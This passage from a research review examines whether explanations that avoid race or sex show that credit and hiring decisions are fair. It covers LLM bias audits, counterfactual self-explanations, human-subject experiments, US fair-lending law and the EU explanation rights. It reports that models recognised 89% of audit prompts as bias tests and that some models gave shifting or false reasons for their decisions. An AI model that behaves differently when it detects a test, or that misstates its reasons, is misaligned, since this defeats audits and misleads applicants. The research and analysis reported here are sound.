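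The average gap also understates how often individual decisions changed. Changing the race suggested by the name altered GPT-3.5-turbo's decision in 1,396 pairs, 953 in favour of the White name and 443 in favour of the Black one. These pairs were 5.8% of the total, almost three times the gap. Some of these differences may come from the particular names rather than race, since Gillani and Baig found that choices also varied significantly between names within the same group.

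The newest models may treat applicants with different names more equally. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons between groups, but they could not rule out modest effects on rankings in lending and triage. When the models saw one application under four different names, they ranked all four equally every time, and 89% of the time they described the request as a test of fairness or bias. Because such an obvious test reveals little, the results for rankings come only from sets in which the applications also differed in quality. Like Gao and colleagues, they asked for decisions without reasons, so their results cannot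 show whether the newest models explain themselves more accurately.

Neighbourhood data produced large effects against minorities in mortgage decisions. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They gave each application to four small models twice, once with the neighbourhood's own income level and share of minority residents, and once with those of a nearby, mostly White neighbourhood with a similar income level. Three models rejected the first version more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B rejected 54.7% of applications with the original figures and 34.0% with those of the mostly White neighbourhoods. The same model favoured Black names more strongly than any other in the hiring tests by Gao and colleagues,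 so the direction of a bias can depend on the task and the cue as well as on the model.

The models had to choose their reasons for refusal from nine standard categories, none of which refers to race or neighbourhood, so every explanation avoided protected features by design. But when a model refused both versions of an application, it often gave different reasons for the two refusals. The table shows some of the larger differences.

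| Reason | Model | Neighbourhoods | Cited for minority version | Cited for White version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collateral | Llama-3.1-8B | Hispanic, New York | 39.7% | 25.4% |
| Credit history | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Hispanic, Illinois | 57.9% | 49.6% |
| Incomplete application | Qwen2.5-7B | Black, Illinois | 78.1% | 66.7% |
| "Other" | Mistral-7B | Hispanic, New York | 51.3% | 7.7% |

The files contained no credit history, and the ratio of loan to home value was the same in both versions. Mistral-7B refused the two versions at almost the same rate, so comparing only its decisions would have missed the difference in its reasons. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap in refusals from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but the model then began to cite credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods.

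These figures may overstate the problem for real lenders. The models were much smaller than the leading ones, and three of them were not prompted in the format they were trained on. The files also lacked facts, such as credit scores, that might have made the neighbourhood matter less.

### Counterfactuals that a model writes about itself

A language model can also explain a decision by stating what would have had to differ for it to decide otherwise. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) compared such explanations with the models' actual predictions. They used three simple tasks, each with fewer than 2,000 possible inputs: predicting income from age and education, house prices from size and numbers of rooms and floors, and heart disease from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. They ran seven models on every input, so they knew the nearest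 input that would change each prediction.

When asked just for a counterfactual, the models usually gave one that worked but changed far too much. OpenAI's o3, asked what would raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, described the largest house possible in 46% of cases. On average, 3% of the answers matched a nearest counterfactual. When the models were asked for the smallest change that would work, that share rose to 15%, but many of the changes were too small to alter the prediction. On the income task, the share that altered it fell from 97% to 36%.

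Both kinds of error matter for fairness. An answer that changes too much may include sex even if sex made no difference, so the inference that Wachter and colleagues drew from nearest counterfactuals no longer holds. If an answer changes too little, it may leave sex out but be false, and then it doesn't even show that the person could have got another outcome without changing sex.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten older open models by asking each to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the model's own classification of the text would change. Each doubling of model size raised the success rate by about 12 points. Asking a model to identify its reasons before editing brought the edits closer to the evidence that people had marked as relevant, which can make an explanation more convincing. However,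 those edits were less likely to change the classification, which made them less accurate as explanations of the model's decision.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. They got the correct answers for training by running the model several times with and without the edit and comparing how often the behaviour occurred. Training substantially improved the models' predictions, even on new kinds of prompt, but a stronger outside model that only read the conversation did about as well. In a separate test, a model trained on another model's behaviour predicted that behaviour as well as the other model did. Karvonen and colleagues found no evidence that a model has special access to the causes of its own behaviour, and they note that anyone who can run the model can try the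 edit.

Suppose a language model replaces the bank's formula, which gives men 5 extra points, and makes the same decisions. It refuses the woman on £35,000 and writes that she would have got the loan on £38,000. This explanation avoids protected features but is false, and she may wait for a raise that will not be enough. If the model had written £40,000, the explanation would be true but would still not show that the decision was unbiased. The bank can check whether an explanation is true by running her file again with the income it gives.

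## Experiments with people who judge fairness from explanations

A woman who is truthfully told that she would have got a loan if she earned £40,000 may wrongly infer that the bank ignores sex. Researchers study how people reason from explanations by showing them automated decisions and measuring how fair they think the system is. Some also check whether people rate biased decisions as less fair than unbiased ones. In other experiments, people make the final decision themselves with a system's advice, and researchers test whether explanations make those decisions fairer. An explanation can change one of these outcomes without changing the others.

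### The same advice with different explanations

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 online participants to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. An AI system recommended an answer for each one. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw highlights on the words that had counted most toward it, which were job-related words such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". A third group saw the recommendation with highlights on words associated with gender, such as pronouns, "husband" and "wife".

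The highlights came from two models, but the researchers chose biographies on which the models agreed, so all participants got the same 14 recommendations. Eight were correct. The six mistakes followed gender stereotypes, as three female professors were labelled as teachers and three male teachers were labelled as professors.

Participants who had seen highlights then rated the system's procedures from 1 (unfair) to 5 (fair). The average rating was 3.53 when the highlighted words were job-related and 2.54 when they were gendered. Participants thought the system was fairer when its explanations avoided gender, although it made the same mistakes about the same women in both cases.

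These participants may have been right, since the questions were about procedures, and guessing someone's job from the word "wife" is a worse procedure than guessing it from "kindergarten". But their ratings did not indicate how the recommendations treated women.

*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, three of whose four authors ran this experiment, separates perceived fairness from formal fairness, which can be calculated from a model's decisions. It argues that explanations should aim to make people consider a system fair if and only if it is. Other experiments it cites suggest that this is hard. In one, people's ratings depended mainly on whether the outcome was favourable. In another, explanations raised ratings of fairness even when the scenario presented the model as unfair.

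The survey also describes an experiment by John-Mathews on how well different explanations reveal unfair treatment. Companies have an incentive to pick the least revealing explanation, because it attracts less negative feedback.

### Whether people can pick out the biased decisions

An early experiment did use counterfactuals. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked 160 American online workers to judge predictions about whether defendants would reoffend. The model, trained on the Compas data, used race along with age, criminal history and the severity of the charge. Each participant saw six predictions, two of which would have changed if the defendant's race alone had been different, and rated from 1 to 7 how fairly the software had made each one.

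Half of the participants saw a model trained on the original data, and half saw one trained on data altered to reduce racial bias. Each participant got one of four kinds of explanation:

- the weight of each feature in the model
- statistics about past defendants who shared each feature
- the outcomes of the most similar past defendants
- counterfactuals, for example that a defendant called Nolan would have got the opposite prediction if he had been white

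On average, people rated the biased predictions as less fair than the others. The difference was largest for counterfactuals about the model trained on the original data. This pattern was not statistically significant (p = 0.66) until Dodge and colleagues accounted for participants' views on using race (p = 0.03). A third of participants considered race fair or neutral to use in predicting crime, and a counterfactual about race did not lower their ratings. The result is somewhat tentative because it emerged only after a simpler analysis showed no significant effect.

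It also depends on what the program reported, which was every change to a single feature that reversed the prediction. Race therefore appeared whenever changing it alone was enough. Such a list is closer to the proposal to tell people whether changing their race or sex would have helped than to the single counterfactual a lender might choose.

Some participants took the absence of race as a sign of fairness. One, who had seen the feature weights of the model with reduced bias, wrote that "it is fair because it doesn't discriminate by race". Another, who had seen a counterfactual, found the reason "so basic (no prior offenses) that it has to be fair". The second participant was probably right about that prediction, since the program would have listed race if changing race alone had changed the prediction. But the prediction came from the model trained on the original data, and that model did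 count race against Black defendants.

Proxies are harder to notice. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked 350 online participants to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. The applicants came from a real lending website, but the researchers gave each an invented gender and, in some conditions, an invented college. Participants saw either the gender or the college, along with the prediction of a model that used the same information. One model was biased against women, and the other against applicants from women's colleges such as Bryn Mawr. In every set of ten applicants, the model predicted repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women.

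Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had counted for or against the applicant. When the model used gender, the chart lowered their rating of the model's fairness by 0.89 points on a five-point scale and made them 33 percentage points more likely to give unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with the model. When the model used the college, the chart had no significant effect on either measure. Instead, some participants began to count a women's college against applicants, as the model did, and one wrote that an applicant "didn't go to a good college".

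Every participant in this experiment saw a biased model, so the lower ratings could reflect a general suspicion of systems that use gender. The experiment by Dodge and colleagues better tests whether people can tell biased decisions from unbiased ones, because each participant saw both.

Results from bar charts apply only partly to counterfactuals. The chart showed gender for every applicant, whereas a counterfactual mentions it only if the explainer selects that change. The failure with colleges would probably recur with counterfactuals. "Had you attended Kenyon instead of Bryn Mawr, you would have got the loan" mentions the proxy, but the reader would still have to know that Bryn Mawr is a women's college and realise why that matters.

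### Whether final decisions become fairer

The bar charts made participants' own decisions less fair, even when the charts helped them notice the bias. Goyal and colleagues measured fairness as the rate at which participants accepted women divided by the rate at which they accepted men. The charts lowered this ratio by 0.13 when the model used gender and by 0.10 when it used the college. Participants' acceptance of women fell by 13 and 7 percentage points respectively, while their acceptance of men hardly changed. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people rationalise a model's unfair predictions. They also cite an experiment on rental housing in which explanations led people to make less fair decisions, even after they lost access to the model.

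Part of the drop may come from the scoring. Participants could answer "neutral", which the researchers counted as agreement with the model. People whose written comments mentioned a female applicant's gender tended to predict repayment or answer "neutral". Some people who refused to endorse a biased prediction may therefore have been counted as endorsing it.

The charts also raised accuracy by 4 percentage points for the gender model and 2 for the college model. But the researchers had assigned genders so that women in the data repaid on time less often than men, which made people who followed the biased model more accurate.

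In the experiment with biographies, people who rated the system least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who rated it fairest. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the University of Texas, Gallaga reports a difference of 4.5 percentage points between gendered and job-related highlights.

The extra overrides were no more likely to be right. Participants classified 59.5% of the biographies correctly without highlights, 56.9% with job-related highlights and 58.0% with gendered highlights, but the differences were not significant. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 57.1%.

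The highlights did change how the mistakes were divided between women and men. Without highlights, participants mistook 41% of the women professors for teachers, but only 22% of the men, a gap of about 19 percentage points. Gendered highlights cut the gap to 9.7 points, partly because participants corrected more of the mistakes about women and partly because they wrongly classified more men as teachers. Job-related highlights widened the gap, even though people considered them fairer than gendered ones.

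Schoeffer and colleagues do not conclude that explanations should highlight gendered words. The improvement came from a general suspicion of stereotypical advice, which helped because the system's mistakes were stereotypical. If its mistakes had favoured women, the same suspicion could have widened the gap.

### Telling people about the bias directly

Goyal and colleagues also tested what happens when people learn that a model is biased. After judging the first ten applicants, participants read that the model had accepted women at less than 80% of the rate for men, a common warning sign of discrimination in US law. Some participants who had the college model also saw which colleges were associated with women. Participants then judged ten more applicants.

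The table shows the effects for the college model. Changes in brackets were not statistically significant.

| Comparison | Fairness rating (1–5) | Gave unfairness as a reason to disagree | Women's acceptance rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar charts alone | (+0.11) | (−3 points) | −0.10 |
| Bias disclosed, no charts | (−0.21) | (+4 points) | (+0.04) |
| Bias and link to gender disclosed, no charts | −0.42 | +16 points | (+0.06) |
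| Bias disclosed, with charts | −0.43 | (+3 points) | +0.10 |
| Bias and link to gender disclosed, with charts | −0.66 | +22 points | +0.16 |
| Charts and both disclosures, compared with none of them | −0.46 | +15 points | (+0.03) |

Disclosing the link between colleges and gender helped people recognise the bias, with or without charts. It made their decisions significantly fairer only when they also had the charts, and this improvement mostly undid the harm the charts had caused. As the last row shows, people with both the charts and the disclosures recognised the bias more often than people with neither, but their decisions were not significantly fairer.

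Some participants deferred to the model even after learning about its bias. One wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Others couldn't remember which colleges were for women. A lender could avoid this problem by labelling the women's colleges.

An explanation can also show a model's bias at the time of each decision. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision-Making* with 48 Americans, including equal numbers of Black and white men and women. Participants decided whether to grant parole to candidates whose profiles were based on the Compas data. The researchers matched the candidates so that the same criminal histories appeared for each race and sex.

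Participants made decisions alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The chart showed the size and direction of the bias and how much each feature contributed to it. No counterfactual about one person could provide this information about how a model treats groups.

| | Alone | With AI | With AI and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
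| Average accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average gap in accuracy by race of candidate | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Average gap in accuracy by sex of candidate | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Gap expected from chance alone | about 27 points | about 19 points | about 14 points |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer than unaided decisions without reducing accuracy. But they measured the size of each participant's gap and ignored its direction, which makes the gaps larger when people make fewer decisions. The last row gives the average gap for someone who has no bias and is right 60% of the time. This gap falls about as much as the measured gaps do, so the difference in the number of decisions may explain the entire improvement. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and found that this difference had no significant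 effect, but the last row suggests the effect was large.

They also report that the average share of parole denials that were correct was 45% for people deciding alone and 63% for those with the charts. Half of the candidates had reoffended, so people who are right 60% of the time must be right about more than half of their denials when those denials are pooled. The 45% average may be low because some participants denied parole to few candidates or none, which is more likely with eight decisions than with 32.

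The biases in the charts were random numbers because the researchers had no access to the Compas model. Participants therefore couldn't use the charts to work out which recommendations were wrong. A better test would use a real model's biases and the same number of decisions in each condition.

### What people want from a counterfactual

In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), about 200 people rated counterfactuals on overall satisfaction and on seven qualities, including fairness. The ratings tended to rise and fall together, and every scenario that scored low on fairness also scored low on satisfaction. A low fairness rating may therefore mean only that someone disliked the explanation, so it is weak evidence that they noticed an unfair decision. Participants especially valued changes they could make and believed would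 work.

In a pilot for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), 20 online workers preferred the nearest counterfactual in only 64% of cases. In a further study, 41 people were given realistic credit applications over two days. The researchers used the results to build a model of how people choose between counterfactuals, which predicted their preferences with 84% accuracy. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), 167 people rated 85 counterfactuals on qualities such as how satisfying they were and whether the model's prediction seemed accurate.

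Such ratings can help designers give better advice. But people prefer changes that they can make, so a bank that followed the ratings would seldom mention sex or race. Barocas and colleagues saw the same problem in choosing counterfactuals by how easy the changes are to make.

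## Evidence from credit decisions and the law

A US lender that refuses a credit application must give its reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress passed in 1974 to ban lending discrimination by sex or marital status and extended in 1976 to race, religion, national origin, age and other grounds. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now writes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. Lenders call the letter that gives the reasons an adverse action notice.

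### What an adverse action notice contains

The lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on these notices, requires the lender to disclose the principal reasons and to describe accurately the factors it actually considered or scored. The lender cannot just cite its internal policies or a failed score, according to *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* from the trade association America's Credit Unions. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough even if the problem was that the applicant had moved recently. The commentary also says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

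These reasons are less informative than a counterfactual. A woman given "income" as the reason does not learn whether she needed to earn £1,000 or £20,000 more. The lender also doesn't have to show that the listed factors guarantee a refusal, so the reasons are not sufficient in the formal sense and cannot prove that the decision was unbiased.

Lenders also have some freedom in choosing which reasons to list. The commentary describes two acceptable methods for scoring systems. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and the other with the average for all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 50 and an applicant scores 40:

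| | Income | Length of residence | Savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 20 | 8 | 12 | 40 |
| Average of those who just passed | 24 | 15 | 12 | 51 |
| Average of all applicants | 30 | 13 | 15 | 58 |

Her main problem is length of residence under the first method (7 points behind) and income under the second (10 points behind). Barocas and colleagues criticised this kind of hidden choice.

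If the model is lawful, an accurate notice will normally not list sex, because lenders are not allowed to use it in credit scoring. But ECOA lets lenders use age in some credit scoring systems, so a lawful notice can name a protected feature.

If a lender scored sex, the accuracy rule would require it to tell some applicants so. Suppose that, at the bank that adds 5 points for men and lends at 40 points, half of those who just pass are women on £40,000 and half are men on £35,000. Their averages are 37.5 points for income and 2.5 for sex. A refused woman on £38,000 is above average on income and below it only on sex, so the bank would have to give sex as a reason. This is better than the nearest counterfactual, which was an income of £40,000 whichever scale the bank used. But a lender that knowingly breaks the ban on discrimination has an obvious motive to break the accuracy rule too.

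In its notices, the bank that penalises part-time work can accurately give "part-time employment" as the reason to all 80 people it refuses, and none of them will learn that 60 of the 80 are women.

### Specific reasons from complex models

Some lenders now use models that draw on data from outside the application and the credit file. The CFPB published two circulars on what this means for lenders' notices. The first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), concerned decisions by complex algorithms. In the agency's view, lenders must give specific reasons even if they do not understand their own model well enough to do so.

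In the second circular, the CFPB (2024) said that a lender may not tick the closest item on the agency's sample checklist when the real reason is not on it. If a model rejects an applicant because of her profession, the lender probably can't give the reason as "insufficient projected income", even if it believes that the profession predicts income. A lender that cuts a customer's credit line because of where she shops would also need to give more detail than "purchasing history", such as the type of shop. The circular cites a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that a card company had reduced credit for people who used businesses such as pawn shops and night clubs.

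This degree of detail could help applicants notice proxies. A nurse who reads that nursing counted against her may wonder whether the model disadvantages women, who are a large majority of nurses. She would have little reason to think about sex if she read that her projected income was too low. To find out whether the model disadvantages women, she would still need evidence about other applicants. The circular does not settle that question, and a footnote warns that using a factor may be illegal even if the lender reports it correctly.

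The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, so lenders no longer have the agency's guidance on how it would treat a reason like "insufficient projected income". But such circulars impose no legal requirements of their own, and Regulation B still requires lenders to give specific and accurate reasons.

### Unequal effects after the 2026 rule

American law has recognised two kinds of discrimination in lending. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that burdens a protected group without adequate justification. The penalty for part-time work could count as disparate impact, since it falls mostly on women. Whether it is illegal would depend on the bank's reasons for it.

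For almost fifty years, Regulation B allowed disparate impact claims under what it called the "effects test". According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, a final rule of 22 April 2026 removed the test and added a statement that ECOA does not recognise such claims. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026).

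In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB bases its argument against disparate-impact claims under ECOA mainly on the law's wording. The Supreme Court has relied on phrases about the effects of an action when allowing such claims under other laws. ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" sex, race and the other grounds, and the agency finds no such phrase in it. The agency also fears that lenders worried about unequal effects will start to consider race and sex when they design their policies.

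Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Critics argued that the text of the law supports these claims, and that the claims matter more as lenders adopt artificial intelligence. A 1976 Senate report supports the critics' position, saying that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives. The CFPB accepts that the report is evidence of what Congress intended but gives more weight to the wording of the law.

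The Supreme Court has never decided the question for ECOA, and courts ultimately decide what a statute means. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community developers challenged the rule in federal court in Massachusetts (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes a civil rights group's challenge as the second suit against the rule.

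Other laws still allow claims about unequal effects. The Supreme Court accepted them under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, and New Jersey has its own rule. However, Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the FTC has stopped bringing such claims under federal antidiscrimination law. Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that mortgage lenders have asked a federal court to strike down the New Jersey rule.

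Under the new Regulation B, whether a lender is liable for using a proxy depends largely on why it uses it. Some supporters of the change told the CFPB that the ban on disparate treatment still covers a lender that deliberately uses a proxy to discriminate. A bank that penalised part-time work to keep women out would therefore still be liable. It is much less clear whether a bank would be liable if its model learned the same penalty from the scores of prejudiced loan officers and nobody at the bank knew. Both banks would send the same accurate notice.

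### The Apple Card investigation

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the new Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses own property in common. A customer service agent had been unable to explain the difference to him. A co-founder of Apple replied that he and his wife had a similar experience. Within days Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the credit decisions, raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

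The New York State Department of Financial Services published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). Investigators read several thousand pages of records, interviewed applicants who had complained, and looked for policies that judged women and men by different standards. They also analysed the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, using a statistical method called regression to estimate whether women and men with the same credit characteristics got different results.

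They found no such policy and no violation of fair lending law. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit records, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

At the Department's request, the bank also explained its decision about each person who had complained to the Department, giving reasons such as credit score, income, debts and missed payments. The Department found that the reasons appeared consistent with the bank's policy and that none was unlawful. These explanations avoided protected features, but they were weak evidence that the bank had treated women fairly, because a bank that put women at a disadvantage through something in their credit records could have given the same reasons. The comparison of women and men across the whole dataset was stronger evidence.

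The strength of that comparison depends on which characteristics the investigators held equal. At the bank that penalises part-time work, women and men with the same income and hours always get the same decision, so there is no gap when both are held equal. When only income is held equal, the gap is 40 percentage points. The Department did not publish its list of characteristics or the size of any remaining difference between women and men, so outsiders can't tell whether it held a factor like working hours equal.

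The Department warned that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate past discrimination. For example, payday lenders usually don't report loans that customers repay, but unpaid loans often appear in credit reports. These loans can therefore damage a borrower's credit record but usually don't improve it, and members of minorities are more likely to depend on them. An explanation that gives "credit score" as the reason for refusing such a borrower mentions no protected feature, but it doesn't reveal this disadvantage.

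The explanations mattered more to customers than to the finding. According to the Department, the law requires lenders to give reasons only when they refuse credit, so a customer with a surprisingly low limit had no right to an explanation. The Department thought better explanations could have prevented much of the confusion. Apple and the bank later started a programme that gives some refused applicants steps to follow, such as paying on time and reducing debt. By March 2021, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 of them had got the card. The programme offers useful recourse, but it doesn't show whether the original refusals were fair.

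### The European right to an explanation

In the European Union, the right to an explanation comes from data protection law. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers disputed what this meant until the Court of Justice of the European Union settled part of the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

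A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor credit risk. But the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. The firm added that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was not enough, but Vienna's city authorities declined to enforce the ruling, and she went back to court.

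The Viennese court asked an expert what the firm would have to disclose. The expert's list included the personal data behind the score ("date of birth, address, sex, etc."), the mathematical formula, the value the customer received for each factor, and the ranges of data that would have received the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after the customer's, so that the customer could check the information.

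The Court of Justice held that she has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm actually applied. She must be able to understand which of her personal data the firm used and how. A complex formula is not enough, because most people could not understand it, and a detailed description of every step is not enough either. The right exists so that people can state their view of a decision and contest it.

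The judgment also supports the use of counterfactuals. The Court suggested that the Viennese court could accept an explanation of how far "a variation in the personal data taken into account" would have changed the result. It did not require this form or specify which data a company must vary. If the company must vary all the data it took into account, and sex was part of the calculation, the customer would learn whether a different sex would have changed her result. If the company also varied protected features in combination, this would amount to the test for a biased decision. If the company may choose which data to vary, it could describe the effect of a different address and leave out the effect of sex.

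A firm's duty to identify the data it used in a decision is a partial safeguard. A customer who learns that the firm used her sex can ask what difference it made, even if the firm's counterfactual concerns her address. But she can't learn from a list of the data whether her address served as a proxy for something else.

Companies can't refuse an explanation merely by claiming that the information is a trade secret or contains other people's personal data. The Court held that they must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. This could matter in discrimination cases, because a judge may be able to see how a firm scored other customers even if the person who complained cannot.

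The case was about access to information, and the Court did not examine whether the score discriminated against anyone. The expert's list shows that sex was thought relevant enough to disclose, but not what effect sex had on the score.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. A person can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, this one can apply when a human made the final decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

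The Act originally set Article 86 to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so a lender and an applicant could disagree about whether the applicant can already rely on Article 86.

### Explanations as evidence of discrimination

European law draws much the same distinction as American law. Under the directive on equal treatment of women and men in access to goods and services, direct discrimination means treating a woman less favourably than a man in a comparable situation because of her sex. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral rule puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may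 presume discrimination, the other side must prove there was none.

A protected-free explanation is relevant to some parts of such a case and useless for others:

| Question | Evidence that helps to answer it | What a true, protected-free explanation adds |
|---|---|---|
| Did sex itself change the decision? | The model's output when only the recorded sex changes; how the lender treated similar men | A sufficient reason supports the lender, but a counterfactual does not |
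| Did the lender choose a proxy on purpose? | Internal documents and testimony about how it built the model | Almost nothing |
| Does a neutral rule burden women more? | Refusal rates for women and men under that rule | The name of a factor to investigate |
| Is the rule justified? | Data on repayment; whether a less harmful rule would work as well | Nothing |

The explanation may thus be more useful to the applicant than to the lender. A woman refused credit for working part-time knows which rule to challenge, and can ask a regulator or a court to find out how many women and men it excludes. The lender can't answer her by pointing out that the explanation doesn't mention sex, because indirect discrimination claims concern neutral rules.

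A false explanation can also help a woman challenge a loan denial. If the bank says it rejected her because she works part-time, but it has lent to men with the same hours and income, her hours were probably not the real reason. To make this argument, she would need to know about the loans to those men, and a notice about her own application would not include that information.

Regulators could look for such patterns if lenders had to report their reasons along with the race and sex of applicants. But on 1 May 2026 the US CFPB removed the reasons for refusals from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans, so researchers will not be able to use those reports to check whether lenders give women and men different reasons for refusing them.
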